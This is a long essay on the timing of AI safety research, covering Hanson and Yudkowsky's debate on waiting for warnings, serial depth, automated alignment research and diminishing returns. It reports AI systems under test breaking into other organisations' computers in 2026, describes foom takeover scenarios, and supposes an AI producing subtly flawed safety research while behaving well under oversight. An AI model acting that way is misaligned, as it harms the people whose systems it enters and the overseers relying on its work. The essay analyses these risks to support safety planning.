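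However, the Dartmouth researchers underestimated how hard it was to build AI, and that kind of error gives safety researchers more time. If building AI and making it safe are both harder than they look, the errors may cancel out. Alexander's point holds better for someone waiting for a signal, because an unexpectedly hard safety problem takes longer to prepare for, and slow AI progress before the signal doesn't lengthen the warning time after it. In the example above, if the research takes sixteen years instead of eight, waiting fails in the 2050 case as well.

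### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the fullest case against an early start. He and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a blog they had once shared. When the debate came out as a free e-book, a post at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came at all, would come gradually and in many places.

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson accepted that a sudden takeoff, which he and Yudkowsky called "foom", would justify early work. In this scenario, a small team finds a big improvement to the structure of its AI, and the improved system quickly helps find several more. Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less in the meantime. Within hours to months, the one system is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or improving itself, and it takes over. This requires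 one small group to improve faster than everyone else combined, so it doesn't follow just from machines becoming far smarter than people, even if that happens soon.

Hanson thought this was possible but unlikely. Without it, he expected people to control AI roughly as they control organisations. Firms and governments are already more powerful than any individual, and in many ways smarter, but law, competition, social norms and politics restrain them. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) he gave the example of an AI that schedules taxis. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He thought people had usually learned to control systems by seeing in detail how they did their jobs, which nobody could yet do for advanced AI.

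Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that "probably now isn't the right time" for whatever effort people were putting in. He asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or addiction to social media. He also thought engineers who successfully anticipate failures, as they do for nuclear plants, almost always work from a concrete design, going through which pipe might burst and what would happen next.

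Whether a warning would come in time depends largely on what Hanson calls "lumpiness", the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Suppose the average wait for advanced AI is two hundred years. If AI could appear all at once in any year, there is a half-percent chance that it comes next year, which Hanson agreed was high enough to do something about. In that case, if preparation takes ten years, there is about a 5% chance that AI arrives before people who start today have finished. But if progress is smooth, AI will take two hundred years, give or take perhaps 10%, and nobody needs to start preparing for well over a century.

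Hanson had some evidence that progress is usually smooth. The most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field. The best locomotives got faster and more efficient mostly in small steps over decades. But citations measure what researchers pay attention to, not how much a discovery adds to what a machine can do. Hanson's account of human evolution also fits a sudden takeoff better than he allows. He thinks modest improvements in observing, imitating and speaking took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could build on each other's discoveries and left other apes far behind. In 2017 he had named a large natural threshold as another way for foom to happen. The human case took a very long time, but it shows that smooth progress in individual abilities can produce a jump in the overall result.

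Even on Hanson's view, the warning might be too short. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him predicting from past changes in economic growth that the next great transition would take roughly a decade. He thought that was plenty of time for the standard testing of large computer systems to find problems. The critic who wrote the reply did not see what justified projecting this trend. A decade is also no longer than the preparation time in the example above. It would be enough for Hanson if the work were mostly testing and repair, but too little for Soares and Fallenstein, who thought people would need new theory first.

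A gradual takeoff could still come soon. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who also expected gradual progress, argued in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that slower takeoff means faster progress. If AI improves steadily, systems somewhat below the superhuman level will be changing the world before superhuman ones arrive. Hanson expected both a gradual takeoff and a wait of at least a century, but these are separate claims. Both of the 2026 forecasts given earlier are far sooner than his.

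Hanson said the right number of people working on AI safety was never zero, because somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come, and that a hundred might be enough, or even ten. The whole field in 2014 can hardly have been larger than a hundred people. He therefore accepted a field of that size but objected to its growth and, above all, to its share of the attention given to the long-term future.

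### Smoke without an alarm

People might have years of warning and still not use them. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it, even when it made them cough. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

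Yudkowsky thought each student was afraid of looking panicky and so tried to look calm while checking on the others, who were doing the same. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a running human-level AI would serve as a fire alarm for AI risk. He expected plenty of earlier signs, but thought people could always dispute what they meant.

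Yudkowsky's historical examples are of people who were very close to a breakthrough and did not know it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Everyone else was even worse placed to predict these breakthroughs, because the timing depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. He also thought that AI researchers judged how far away advanced AI was by how hard their own work felt. Work at the frontier always feels hard, even in the year before it succeeds, because the tools that will make it easy do not exist yet.

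Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was that no system would reach 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best score was then 50 to 60%, and within a few months it was about 70%. The prediction still stood, but Yudkowsky thought that people who could not say what AI would be unable to do in two years should not be sure about what it would be unable to do in ten.

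The Wright and Fermi stories show that a breakthrough can surprise the people who make it, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky picked two cases where it did. Hanson countered that enthusiasts had been saying for fifty years that the time for space colonies was now. He worried that premature alarm about AI would likewise lead the public to stop listening before the danger was real. Early publicity would then make preparation take longer. This worry applies much less to a few people doing research quietly.

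Yudkowsky's advice does not depend on AI being close. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. Anyone with a good reason to wait could produce a schedule of what they would start and how long before the landing. Anyone without such a schedule is just putting the work off. Yudkowsky had seen this among MIRI's donors, where people who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to give next year when he asked them a year later.

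### Concern that builds by degrees

In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) agreed that the fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious than they should be. But she denied that, even in fires, it stops them from acting until an alarm goes off. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing as well. She thought that when people do leave, they often do so because someone in authority will make trouble if they don't, or because the noise is unbearable. Alarms also wake people who haven't seen any smoke.

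Other dangers rarely come with an alarm either, and people have acted on many of them. A few scientists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA, others opposed them, and the concern grew until it led to the Asilomar conference on the risks. Small groups were already investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence for it in 1976. Several countries then banned some of the chemicals responsible. Grace describes one person saying they smell something, another agreeing, and a third getting up to look, with each making it a little less embarrassing for the next.

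Grace's examples count against Yudkowsky's claim that people who don't act now will probably not act until it is too late. But they are weaker support for waiting, because concern that builds gradually uses up some of the warning time. Grace herself said that the usual process did not look obviously up to the challenge. With ozone and DNA, people could also keep studying the danger while they argued about it, and nothing in the argument required them to finish within five years.

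She also pointed out that fire alarms are designed by people, who decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. Someone who writes such a rule long before any fire doesn't look frightened, which makes it easier to be cautious. AI has no alarm of this kind because nobody has built one. Hanson suggested something similar in 2019, that it might be time to set up a system for tracking progress so that people would know when to start.

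This is probably the best version of the plan to wait, and it meets Yudkowsky's demand for a schedule. But its designers would have to choose a trigger that leaves enough time to prepare, without knowing when the danger will come. Yudkowsky complained that nobody who proposed waiting had named such a trigger and argued convincingly for how many years it would leave. Waiting longer may not make the choice easier. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Ord thought the uncertainty about dates was very unlikely to go away before the events themselves.

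### The pauses of 2026

The summer of 2026 is one example of how people react when capable systems are close. By the end of July, both OpenAI and Anthropic knew that AI systems under test had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies and for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after more incidents.

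Hanson had said that people would see concrete problems before it was too late and deal with them then. The first half of this fits the incidents well. The failures happened in particular systems that people could still stop, and the companies changed their plans within weeks. But the incidents did not work as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. The Associated Press reported at the end of September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI while leading executives were urging caution. This disagreement is closer to the gradual, disputed spread of concern that Grace described.

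Whether the warning came early enough depends on how soon someone builds an AI system that people can't stop, which nobody knows. A pause of a few weeks is long enough for a company to fix its test arrangements, but not to do research that takes years however many people work on it.

The response also drew on more than ten years of earlier work. METR, which investigated one of the incidents for the public, was part of a field that barely existed in 2014. If everyone had taken Ng's advice in 2015, the same incidents might have led to the same pauses, but with far fewer people who knew what to do during them.

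## Research steps that must follow one another

Hiring more people can't make up for a late start on work that has to be done in a fixed order. Ord gave the example of a skyscraper, whose builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they can start on the next, however many builders there are. He called this "serial depth", and it is the only one of his five effects that favours doing technical research early for the sake of its results.

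Ord also pointed to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on managing software projects. Brooks argued that adding people to a late project tends to make it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

### Two plans for the same deadline

A simple formula separates the work that extra people can speed up from the work that they can't:

T = S + P/N

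T is the total time in years, and S is the number of years needed for the steps that must follow one another. P is the person-years of work that researchers can divide among themselves, and N is the number of researchers.

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in 25 years and P is 200. Under one plan, 20 people start work now, and under the other, 1,000 people start in ten years.

| S | 20 people start now | 1,000 people start in ten years |
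|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 15 + 10 = year 25 | 10 + 15 + 0.2 = year 25.2 |
| 5 years | 5 + 10 = year 15 | 10 + 5 + 0.2 = year 15.2 |

The case for an early start depends on S. When S is 15, the second team is fifty times the size of the first and still misses the deadline by about ten weeks. Nearly all of its members have nothing to do for 15 years while a few work through the steps in order, and doubling the team would save only five weeks. When S is 5, the two plans again finish at almost the same time, but about ten years before the deadline, so waiting does no harm.

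A better plan than either of these is for a handful of people to start on the ordered steps now and for the thousand to join them in ten years. This plan meets the deadline for any S up to 24.8 years, whereas the thousand on their own meet it only if S is 14.8 or less. On these figures, the ten-year head start is needed and sufficient when S is between about 15 and 25 years, unnecessary when S is smaller, and too short when S is larger.

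The formula assumes that nobody can begin the shareable work until the ordered steps are finished. If both can be done at the same time, 20 people starting now need only about 15 years when S is 15, so the formula may understate what a small early team can do. It also leaves out the coordination problems Brooks described, which would slow the large team down.

Hiring more people can't shorten S, the number of years taken up by research steps that must follow one another. Anyone who plans to wait for a warning before starting therefore needs it at least S years before advanced AI arrives.

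### How large S might be

Ord said serial depth was the factor he was least certain of. He thought it would obviously be a mistake to leave all the research to the last possible year, but he did not know how much earlier it needed to begin. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most. If S is two years, the thousand researchers in the example could start in year 22 and still finish with some months to spare. He was also unsure how to weigh an early start against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

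Business may be a poor guide here, because firms mostly take on projects they expect to finish within a few years. Such projects would have short chains of steps even if basic research often has long ones. But Ord's figure had some basis, and the people who thought S was much larger had little basis for a different figure.

A later essay, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), estimated that the alignment problem would take about 50 years to solve. It assumed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. Both numbers are rough guesses, and 50 years is not an estimate of S, because the rate of progress depends partly on how many people are working on the problem.

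The same essay gives reasons for and against expecting a larger field to make faster progress. More researchers can work on more subproblems at once, although each may become less productive as the field grows. A larger field is also likely to include more exceptional people, which could shorten S itself if a hard step can't be taken until someone capable of it joins the field.

### Yudkowsky's claim about insight

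Yudkowsky (2013) made the most influential argument for a large S in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. He thought the most likely reason for failing to build one was the serial depth of the research. People needed a theory of how an AI could keep improving itself without its goals changing, and he expected developing it to require mathematics and new insights that built on one another.

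He thought the work of building an unfriendly AI would be easier to divide among many teams. Each could contribute a piece, somebody could combine the pieces, and more computing power could make up for gaps in understanding. If so, adding many new researchers would help the people building AI more than it would help the people trying to make it safe.

The case for an early start doesn't strictly need this comparison, but the comparison matters because the deadline can move. If adding engineers can bring AI forward from 25 years away to 14, and adding safety researchers can't bring S below 15, a boom in AI can leave too little time for safety research. If the deadline were fixed, it would make no difference how easily the work of building AI could be divided.

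Yudkowsky was uncomfortable with his own conclusion that slower economic growth might be good news. Growth pays for more research of every kind, and he thought this would speed up the arrival of unfriendly AI more than the work on Friendly AI. He wrote that he would prefer worlds where the default date for unfriendly AI was 2055 instead of 2035. He asked whether a well-meaning person should avoid chances to speed up the economy, but he did not suggest that anyone try to slow it down, since the effect would probably be tiny and many ways of doing it would be risky.

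### The odds

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the conclusion relied on too many claims at once. He listed five and thought that none of them deserved a probability above one half. He put the chance that all five were true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered with rough odds of his own:

- Whether AI is friendly matters more for the future than anything else. Yudkowsky gave this odds of between 5:1 and 10:1.
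- Advanced AI will come quite soon, and people are already doing relevant work. Yudkowsky did not think that this mattered much. Even 80 years would not have convinced him that there was enough time.
- Success depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals, and the main difficulty in developing one is serial depth. Christiano had counted these as two claims. Yudkowsky merged them into the claim that Friendly AI involves problems that need insight and are harder to share out than the work of building an unfriendly AI. He gave this between 2:1 and 4:1.
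- Economic growth today has a real effect on AI work. He gave this 10:1 or better, assuming the first claim.

Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives a probability of about 50% to 66%, while Christiano's figure is under 1%. Part of the gap comes from how they divided the argument. Yudkowsky complained that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even an event that has already happened, such as the moon landing. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky had described one particular route by which growth could do harm, and that things could turn out in many other ways.

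Neither of them had data on how far researchers can divide safety work among themselves. Yudkowsky's ratio of 2:1 to 4:1 was a judgement about a theory that did not exist yet. He acknowledged that this was the weakest part of his argument, but thought the opposite claim, that safety research is the easier of the two to divide, was weaker still.

His remark about 80 years complicates the argument that serial depth is a reason to start early. If the ordered steps take that long and AI arrives in 25 years, even people who start at once will not finish in time. Unless AI comes late or a partial theory is enough, the only remedy is to delay AI.

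### Whether more people would make things worse

Christiano also doubted that more researchers would do any harm. He compared the problem to a dam whose safety depends on a good theoretical understanding. Hiring more people, he argued, does not normally make anyone understand the dam less, even though one of them might stumble on a quick way to build it. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a million extra knowledge workers who arrive this year and leave the next. He did not find it obvious that they would make the relevant AI work more parallel, unless people were already doing much of that work.

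The dam comparison leaves out competition. A dam usually has one owner, who can make the builders wait for the engineers. In Yudkowsky's picture, the people building AI don't wait, and whoever finishes first decides the outcome.

Christiano also objected that the effect would be small. He estimated that if the story were true, a 1% rise in productivity lasting one year would make the future about 0.002% worse. He gave the story a 1% chance of being true, which reduced the expected loss to 0.00002%. He expected other effects of growth to be far larger and mostly good, because growth speeds up what people are trying to do, including education and better government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. Fewer wars and accidents would therefore happen before technology reached any given level. Yudkowsky asked how this would lead anyone to make better decisions about AI if they also had less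 time to think.

Other commenters questioned the comparison between the two kinds of research. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many mathematicians share work that would otherwise be slow and sequential, and that they had explored new areas quite quickly as a result. Another thought that serial steps limited progress in computer chips more clearly than they limited Friendly AI research. The chip industry already had plenty of money, so it had probably gained all it could from adding people, while safety research had not. If that is right, the people building AI also face a long series of steps that must be done in order, and adding more people can't make advanced AI arrive much sooner.

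In a later podcast interview, Christiano appears to have rejected the idea that safety research is the harder of the two to divide among researchers. He was one of the few people working full-time on alignment, so some of the doubt came from within the field.

### Faster researchers or more researchers

Katja Grace accepted the rest of Yudkowsky's assumptions for the sake of argument, but argued that economic growth makes work less parallel, not more, which helps whichever project is harder to divide among people. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, and can get further before someone unfamiliar with the work has to take over. Robotic cars, and even better coffee lids, also leave more of the day for research. Grace compared growth to slowing time down, because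 people could do more before any given date.

The formula shows where she and Yudkowsky differ. Suppose that S is 15 years and AI is 25 years away.

If growth doubles what everyone gets done in a year, the ordered steps take 7.5 years and AI arrives in 12.5, so safety research still finishes first by the same proportion. If growth instead doubles the speed of AI progress by bringing in more engineers and computers, AI still arrives in 12.5 years, but the ordered steps take 15, so safety research finishes too late.

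Grace thought it was not obvious that a richer economy would have many more AI researchers at any one time, but Yudkowsky thought it would. The AI industry has since attracted enormous amounts of money and many new researchers, which is the kind of boom he worried about. But investors put that money into AI because AI was promising, so the boom is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary economic growth.

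The commenter Wei Dai argued against growth without relying on serial depth. He supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work, done at 10 units a year, and that Friendly AI takes 2,000, done at 1 unit a year. Unfriendly AI then arrives in 100 years with no growth, or in about 35 years if both efforts grow by 5% a year.

In both cases, people have done only about 100 of the 2,000 units on Friendly AI by then, so growth has changed the number of years in which something else might improve the odds, but not the ratio. Yudkowsky's main hope was that the community that cared about the problem would keep growing faster than the economy. That is another reason to value calendar time, but it supports recruiting people early and has nothing to do with research steps.

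### Which research has to be done in order

Nate Soares, who had co-written MIRI's 2014 research agenda, returned to the subject in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He imagined that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

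The four long pieces can be done at the same time, so S is 25 years. If AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If somebody brings it forward by two years, there is too little, even if all 900 person-years of shareable research get done in exchange. Soares was arguing against researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying that it helps safety even more. On his model, they are giving up time, which is scarce, for labor that people could get later by hiring.

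Soares thought the clearest example of research that many people could share was studying the behaviour of an artificial mind once somebody had built one, because a very large number of people could make observations at the same time. His clearest example of research that had to happen in order was finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. A new way of seeing a problem may need a generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of it. They know that version well enough to see what is still confused, and they are young enough to replace it. He thought mathematical analysis and quantum physics had both developed this way.

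By this test, MIRI's 2014 agenda had a large S because it aimed at a theoretical foundation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had a much smaller S because it proposed experiments on existing systems. Serial depth is therefore a reason to start early on theory in particular. This complicates Ord's way of weighing the two effects, because a general theory of minds is also less likely to become obsolete than experiments on existing systems.

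A commenter objected that mathematics and theory are more sequential than almost any other human activity. Engineers can divide up much more of their work, the commenter argued, and wartime governments have used large programmes to speed up technology. The reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody did, many engineers could help to implement it.

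Whether S is large therefore depends on whether safety needs a new theory. Another commenter thought that a practical craft might be enough for AI of about human level, even if it would fail for anything far more capable. Even if safety does need a new theory, people may need the results of a lot of shareable research, such as experiments, before they know which theory to work on and where the long sequence should begin.

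Another reason Soares expected to need a lot of time was that skilled alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times the size would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer pushed in a new direction instead, and he saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes. This shows that the field lacked a shared plan, which is a different problem from a long sequence of steps. Ten people working in ten directions won't finish any one of them ten times faster, but they are more likely than one person to have chosen a direction that works.

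### Leaving the research to AI

Most people in 2014 assumed that humans would do the research. If AI systems can do it, many copies can run at once, which makes N enormous, and each copy may think faster than a person, which shortens S.

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes a scenario in which a leading AI developer pauses and uses its lead over its competitors for alignment research. The developer's model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The paper assumes that 100 tokens achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work. The developer can produce about 20 million tokens a second by running copies of the model on the computers that trained it. Each copy produces about 50 tokens a second, and ten copies share the work of one researcher.

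On these figures, the model does as much work as 200,000 people. But it does work that must be done in order only about five times as fast as a person, because each of the ten copies takes a fifth of a second to produce its ten tokens. One month of the developer's lead therefore provides as much work as 40,000 researchers would do in five months.

In the earlier example, such a system would do all 200 person-years of shareable work in about nine hours, but the 15 years of ordered steps would still take it three years. If it became available two years before the dangerous system, it could finish only ten years' worth of those steps, and people would need to have done the other five already. If it became available three years before, people would need no head start. AI labour therefore makes the case for early research much weaker but doesn't remove it. How much early research is needed depends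 on how long AI that can do safety research arrives before AI that people can't control.

The fivefold speedup is only an illustration, and some steps may not speed up at all. People may have to check a result before anyone builds on it, or wait for a large experiment to finish. Suppose such delays make up three of the 15 years, and the other 12 shrink to 2.4. The total would then be 5.4 years, and it could not fall below three however fast the AI researchers worked.

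The example also assumes that the model does the work safely, which is close to the problem the research is supposed to solve. A system that behaves well only while people can stop it might also produce research with a flaw they don't notice. This is partly why Soares and Fallenstein had looked for problems that people could not safely hand over to AI. Working out how to check an AI's research has to come before the other steps, so it is poorly suited to waiting until the AI arrives.

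In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. People would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, for instance about new weapons of mass destruction or governments that use AI to hold on to power. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that people could not always leave these problems to future AI, because some decisions would come before the AI was good enough to help and some chances to act would close early.

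This argument shifts the case for early work from technical research to governance. An AI might one day check a difficult proof or draft a treaty in an afternoon, but governments would still have to negotiate the treaty, sign it and get it through their parliaments, in that order.

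## Why a small field could make extra work more valuable

People who wanted AI safety work to start at once often pointed out how little of it there was. Alexander did so in a Slate Star Codex post by comparing the field's spending with Floyd Mayweather's pay. He also asked readers who saw no point in worrying yet what "amazing other use of resources" they preferred.

In 2016, Karnofsky took a more systematic approach by listing who was working on the problem and who wasn't. AI research was large, growing and well funded by companies. Only a few organisations focused on the risks, and few of their people had much experience of mainstream AI research. Mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to take up the subject, although some private laboratories had expressed informal interest. Elon Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky knew of no other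 private funder on a similar scale. Government funders appeared to work under heavy constraints. He also wanted more institutions with policy expertise to study how governments and companies should respond if AI advanced in different ways.

A list like this shows that a field is small, but not that more work in it would achieve much. The usual link between the two is diminishing returns: the first people in a field take the best opportunities and leave worse ones for those who follow. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a set of research notes from a charity that advises people on careers, tried to quantify this. It argues that society funds each kind of work until the last dollar spent on each does equal good by society's standards. Someone who cares ten times as much about animal suffering as society does should therefore expect an extra dollar spent on reducing it to do about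 ten times as much good, by her own standards, as one spent on other work.

### A hundred years of work or a million

This reasoning works best where people have a rough idea of what extra work will achieve. Nobody in 2014 knew whether making advanced AI safe would take a few dozen people or a few hundred thousand. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) offered a way to reason about problems whose difficulty people don't know even to an order of magnitude. His other examples included building an economical fusion reactor and proving or disproving Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open question about prime numbers. As a rough test, he counted a problem in this group if there was no amount of work X for which the difficulty had more than a 30% chance of lying between X and ten times X.

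He assumed that each problem has a threshold. Any amount of work below the threshold achieves nothing, and work that reaches it solves the problem completely. Since nobody knows where the threshold is, he treated it as evenly spread over orders of magnitude, between the least work that could plausibly be enough (call this *a*) and the most that could plausibly be necessary (*b*). The chance that a total amount of work *x* is enough is then the share of the range that *x* has covered, measured on a logarithmic scale:

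P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The slope of this curve is the extra chance of success from one more unit of work:

1 / (x × ln(b/a))

Suppose the problem needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance for each of the four powers of ten in that range. This passes the 30% test, and ln(b/a) is ln(1,000,000/100), or about 9.21.

| Total researcher-years | Chance that this is enough | What one more year adds |
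|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.5% | 0.00054 |
| 2,000 | 32.5% | 0.000054 |
| 20,000 | 57.5% | 0.0000054 |
| 200,000 | 82.5% | 0.00000054 |

Every doubling of total researcher-years adds the same 7.5 percentage points. Going from 100 to 200 takes 100 researcher-years, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 takes 10,000, so each year of work in the larger field does a hundredth as much good. Even in the small field, one researcher's year has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of changing the outcome, though that could still be an excellent use of a year if the outcome at stake is human extinction.

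The value of an extra year of work depends only weakly on *b*, the estimated maximum difficulty, because *b* appears inside a logarithm. Raising *b* from one million to 100 million researcher-years would reduce that value by only a third. Cotton-Barratt also tried a distribution with no upper limit, which he thought suited someone who knew nothing about the problem, and again found that the value of extra work fell in proportion to 1/x.

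These figures are the chances estimated before any work begins. After 20,000 researcher-years without success, researchers know that the problem is not one of the easier ones. The next year of work then has about a 0.000013 chance of solving it, which is higher than the table suggests. After 200 unsuccessful researcher-years, the chance is 0.00059, so the value of a year falls by a factor of about 46 between these two points instead of 100. The model also treats all work as interchangeable and leaves out how people choose what to try. Economists are still studying that choice. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who has to brainstorm approaches without knowing how hard the problem is.

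### The total at the deadline

Whether a small field favours starting early depends on what *x* counts. For fusion power, it makes sense for *x* to count the work people have done so far or are doing now. A working reactor would bring benefits every year once it was ready, so extra research helps by making it arrive sooner. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gives a rough calculation. If the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of finding one by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much, then each extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit. If the present budget were half as large, each extra dollar would bring twice as much benefit.

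A safeguard against dangerous AI only has to be ready by the time dangerous AI exists, so success depends on whether people have done enough work in total by then. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, therefore defined *x* as all the work people will do on the problem before they need the solution.

The formula contains no dates, which removes much of the apparent case for an early start. Suppose advanced AI arrives in 2060, by which time people have done 20,000 researcher-years of safety work. A year of work in 2015, when the total was perhaps 200, raises the chance of success by 0.0000054, and a year of work in 2059 raises it by exactly the same amount. Alexander's boxing comparison and Karnofsky's list both describe the work people had done or were doing at the time, so a critic could accept every figure in them and still prefer to wait. She might even have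 the better case, since work done in 2059, just before advanced AI arrives, would be less nearsighted.

A small field is a reason to start early only with a further premise, such as that advanced AI might arrive while the field is still small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it arrives after only 200 researcher-years of work in total, and a 90% chance that it arrives after 20,000. A year of work done now counts in both cases and raises the overall chance of success by about 0.000059. A year of work postponed until just before the later arrival counts only in the second case and adds about 0.0000049. Working now is therefore twelve times as valuable, and over nine-tenths of its value comes from the early case. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 comparison of early and late arrival depends on this effect.

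However, this justifies preparing for early arrival, but doesn't justify early work in itself. Ng would have replaced the 10% with a figure close to zero, which would have eliminated the advantage.

The other possibility is that early work increases the amount of later work. Suppose a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger from then on. Adding one researcher-year to 200 is an increase of half a percent, which would raise an eventual total of 20,000 to 20,100. Those 100 extra researcher-years raise the chance of success by 0.00054, as much as a single one would if the deadline came when the total was 200. On this assumption, the value of extra work depends on the field's present size, even if AI is a long way off. This is a strong assumption because it requires growth to keep compounding until the deadline. Cotton-Barratt used it in one of his models and called it probably unrealistic.

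### Too small to be useful

People who praise neglected causes tend to forget that the formula also requires a minimum amount of work. If the total never reaches 100 researcher-years, the chance of success is zero and an extra year adds nothing. The value of extra work jumps when the total reaches 100 and falls after that.

In real fields, the lower limit might come from work that everyone knows is necessary. Cotton-Barratt described a task that combines something of unknown difficulty with a predictable, repetitive part that takes 1,000 units of work. If the example above included such a part, an extra year would be worthless in a field that will only ever reach 200. A field that will reach 1,200 would complete the routine part and put 200 years into the uncertain one, so an extra year there would add 0.00054. The field that is six times as crowded is therefore the better choice.

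*A cause can be too neglected* describes these costs from the experience of someone who looked into very obscure problems in animal welfare, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. In such fields, nobody has written down what works, new organisations have to hire beginners with no one to train them, and donors have never heard of the problem. A commenter thought AI research was in the same position because nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI, so research papers only served to "inform more research papers".

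Small size can also make extra work more valuable within a single organisation. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that economies of scale usually outweigh declining returns while an organisation is small, so a fifth employee can easily achieve more than the fourth did.

In 2016, Karnofsky found few "shovel-ready" opportunities in the field, meaning grants that his staff could make without much preparation, and he expected most of his plans for it to take up a lot of their time. By default he preferred causes where such opportunities already existed. He went ahead because he thought that spending a lot of senior staff time on the field that year would put his organisation in a much better position to find good grants later. For a funder with a lot of money, the need for set-up work may even be a reason to enter a small field, because it can fund all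 of that work and benefit from the better returns afterwards. A donor with $5,000 can't do that, and could reasonably have given to something else.

### How fast the returns fall

The hundredfold difference between a field of 200 and a field of 20,000 comes from assuming that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt warned at the end of his 2015 report that his analysis relied quite a bit on this assumption. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) argued more generally that the number of people or dollars in a field is only a proxy for whether more of them would allow promising work to go ahead, and that converting one into the other requires knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve.

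There is some evidence for the logarithmic curve. In the 1970s the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that scientific fields produced first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially, the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) adds the example of new drugs in the United States, where approvals rose roughly in a straight line while spending grew exponentially. But these examples concern whole fields that solve many problems, while the threshold model is about one problem that people either solve or don't.

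Cotton-Barratt tried to bridge this gap in a companion essay. He considered a field with about as many problems that take 100 to 1,000 researcher-years as problems that take 1,000 to 10,000, and so on, where the harder problems are no more valuable on average. If people solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in work produces roughly the same benefit, so the returns are again logarithmic. This holds fairly well even if people can't tell which problems are easy. He simulated a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with everyone working on all of them at once. With logarithmic returns, extra work would be a fifth as valuable after 1,000 units of work as after 200. In the simulation, it was about a quarter as valuable.

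The result doesn't hold if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. Soares and Fallenstein hoped for a theoretical foundation for the whole subject, which might well be such a discovery. The five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* look more like Cotton-Barratt's imaginary field, where no single discovery matters that much.

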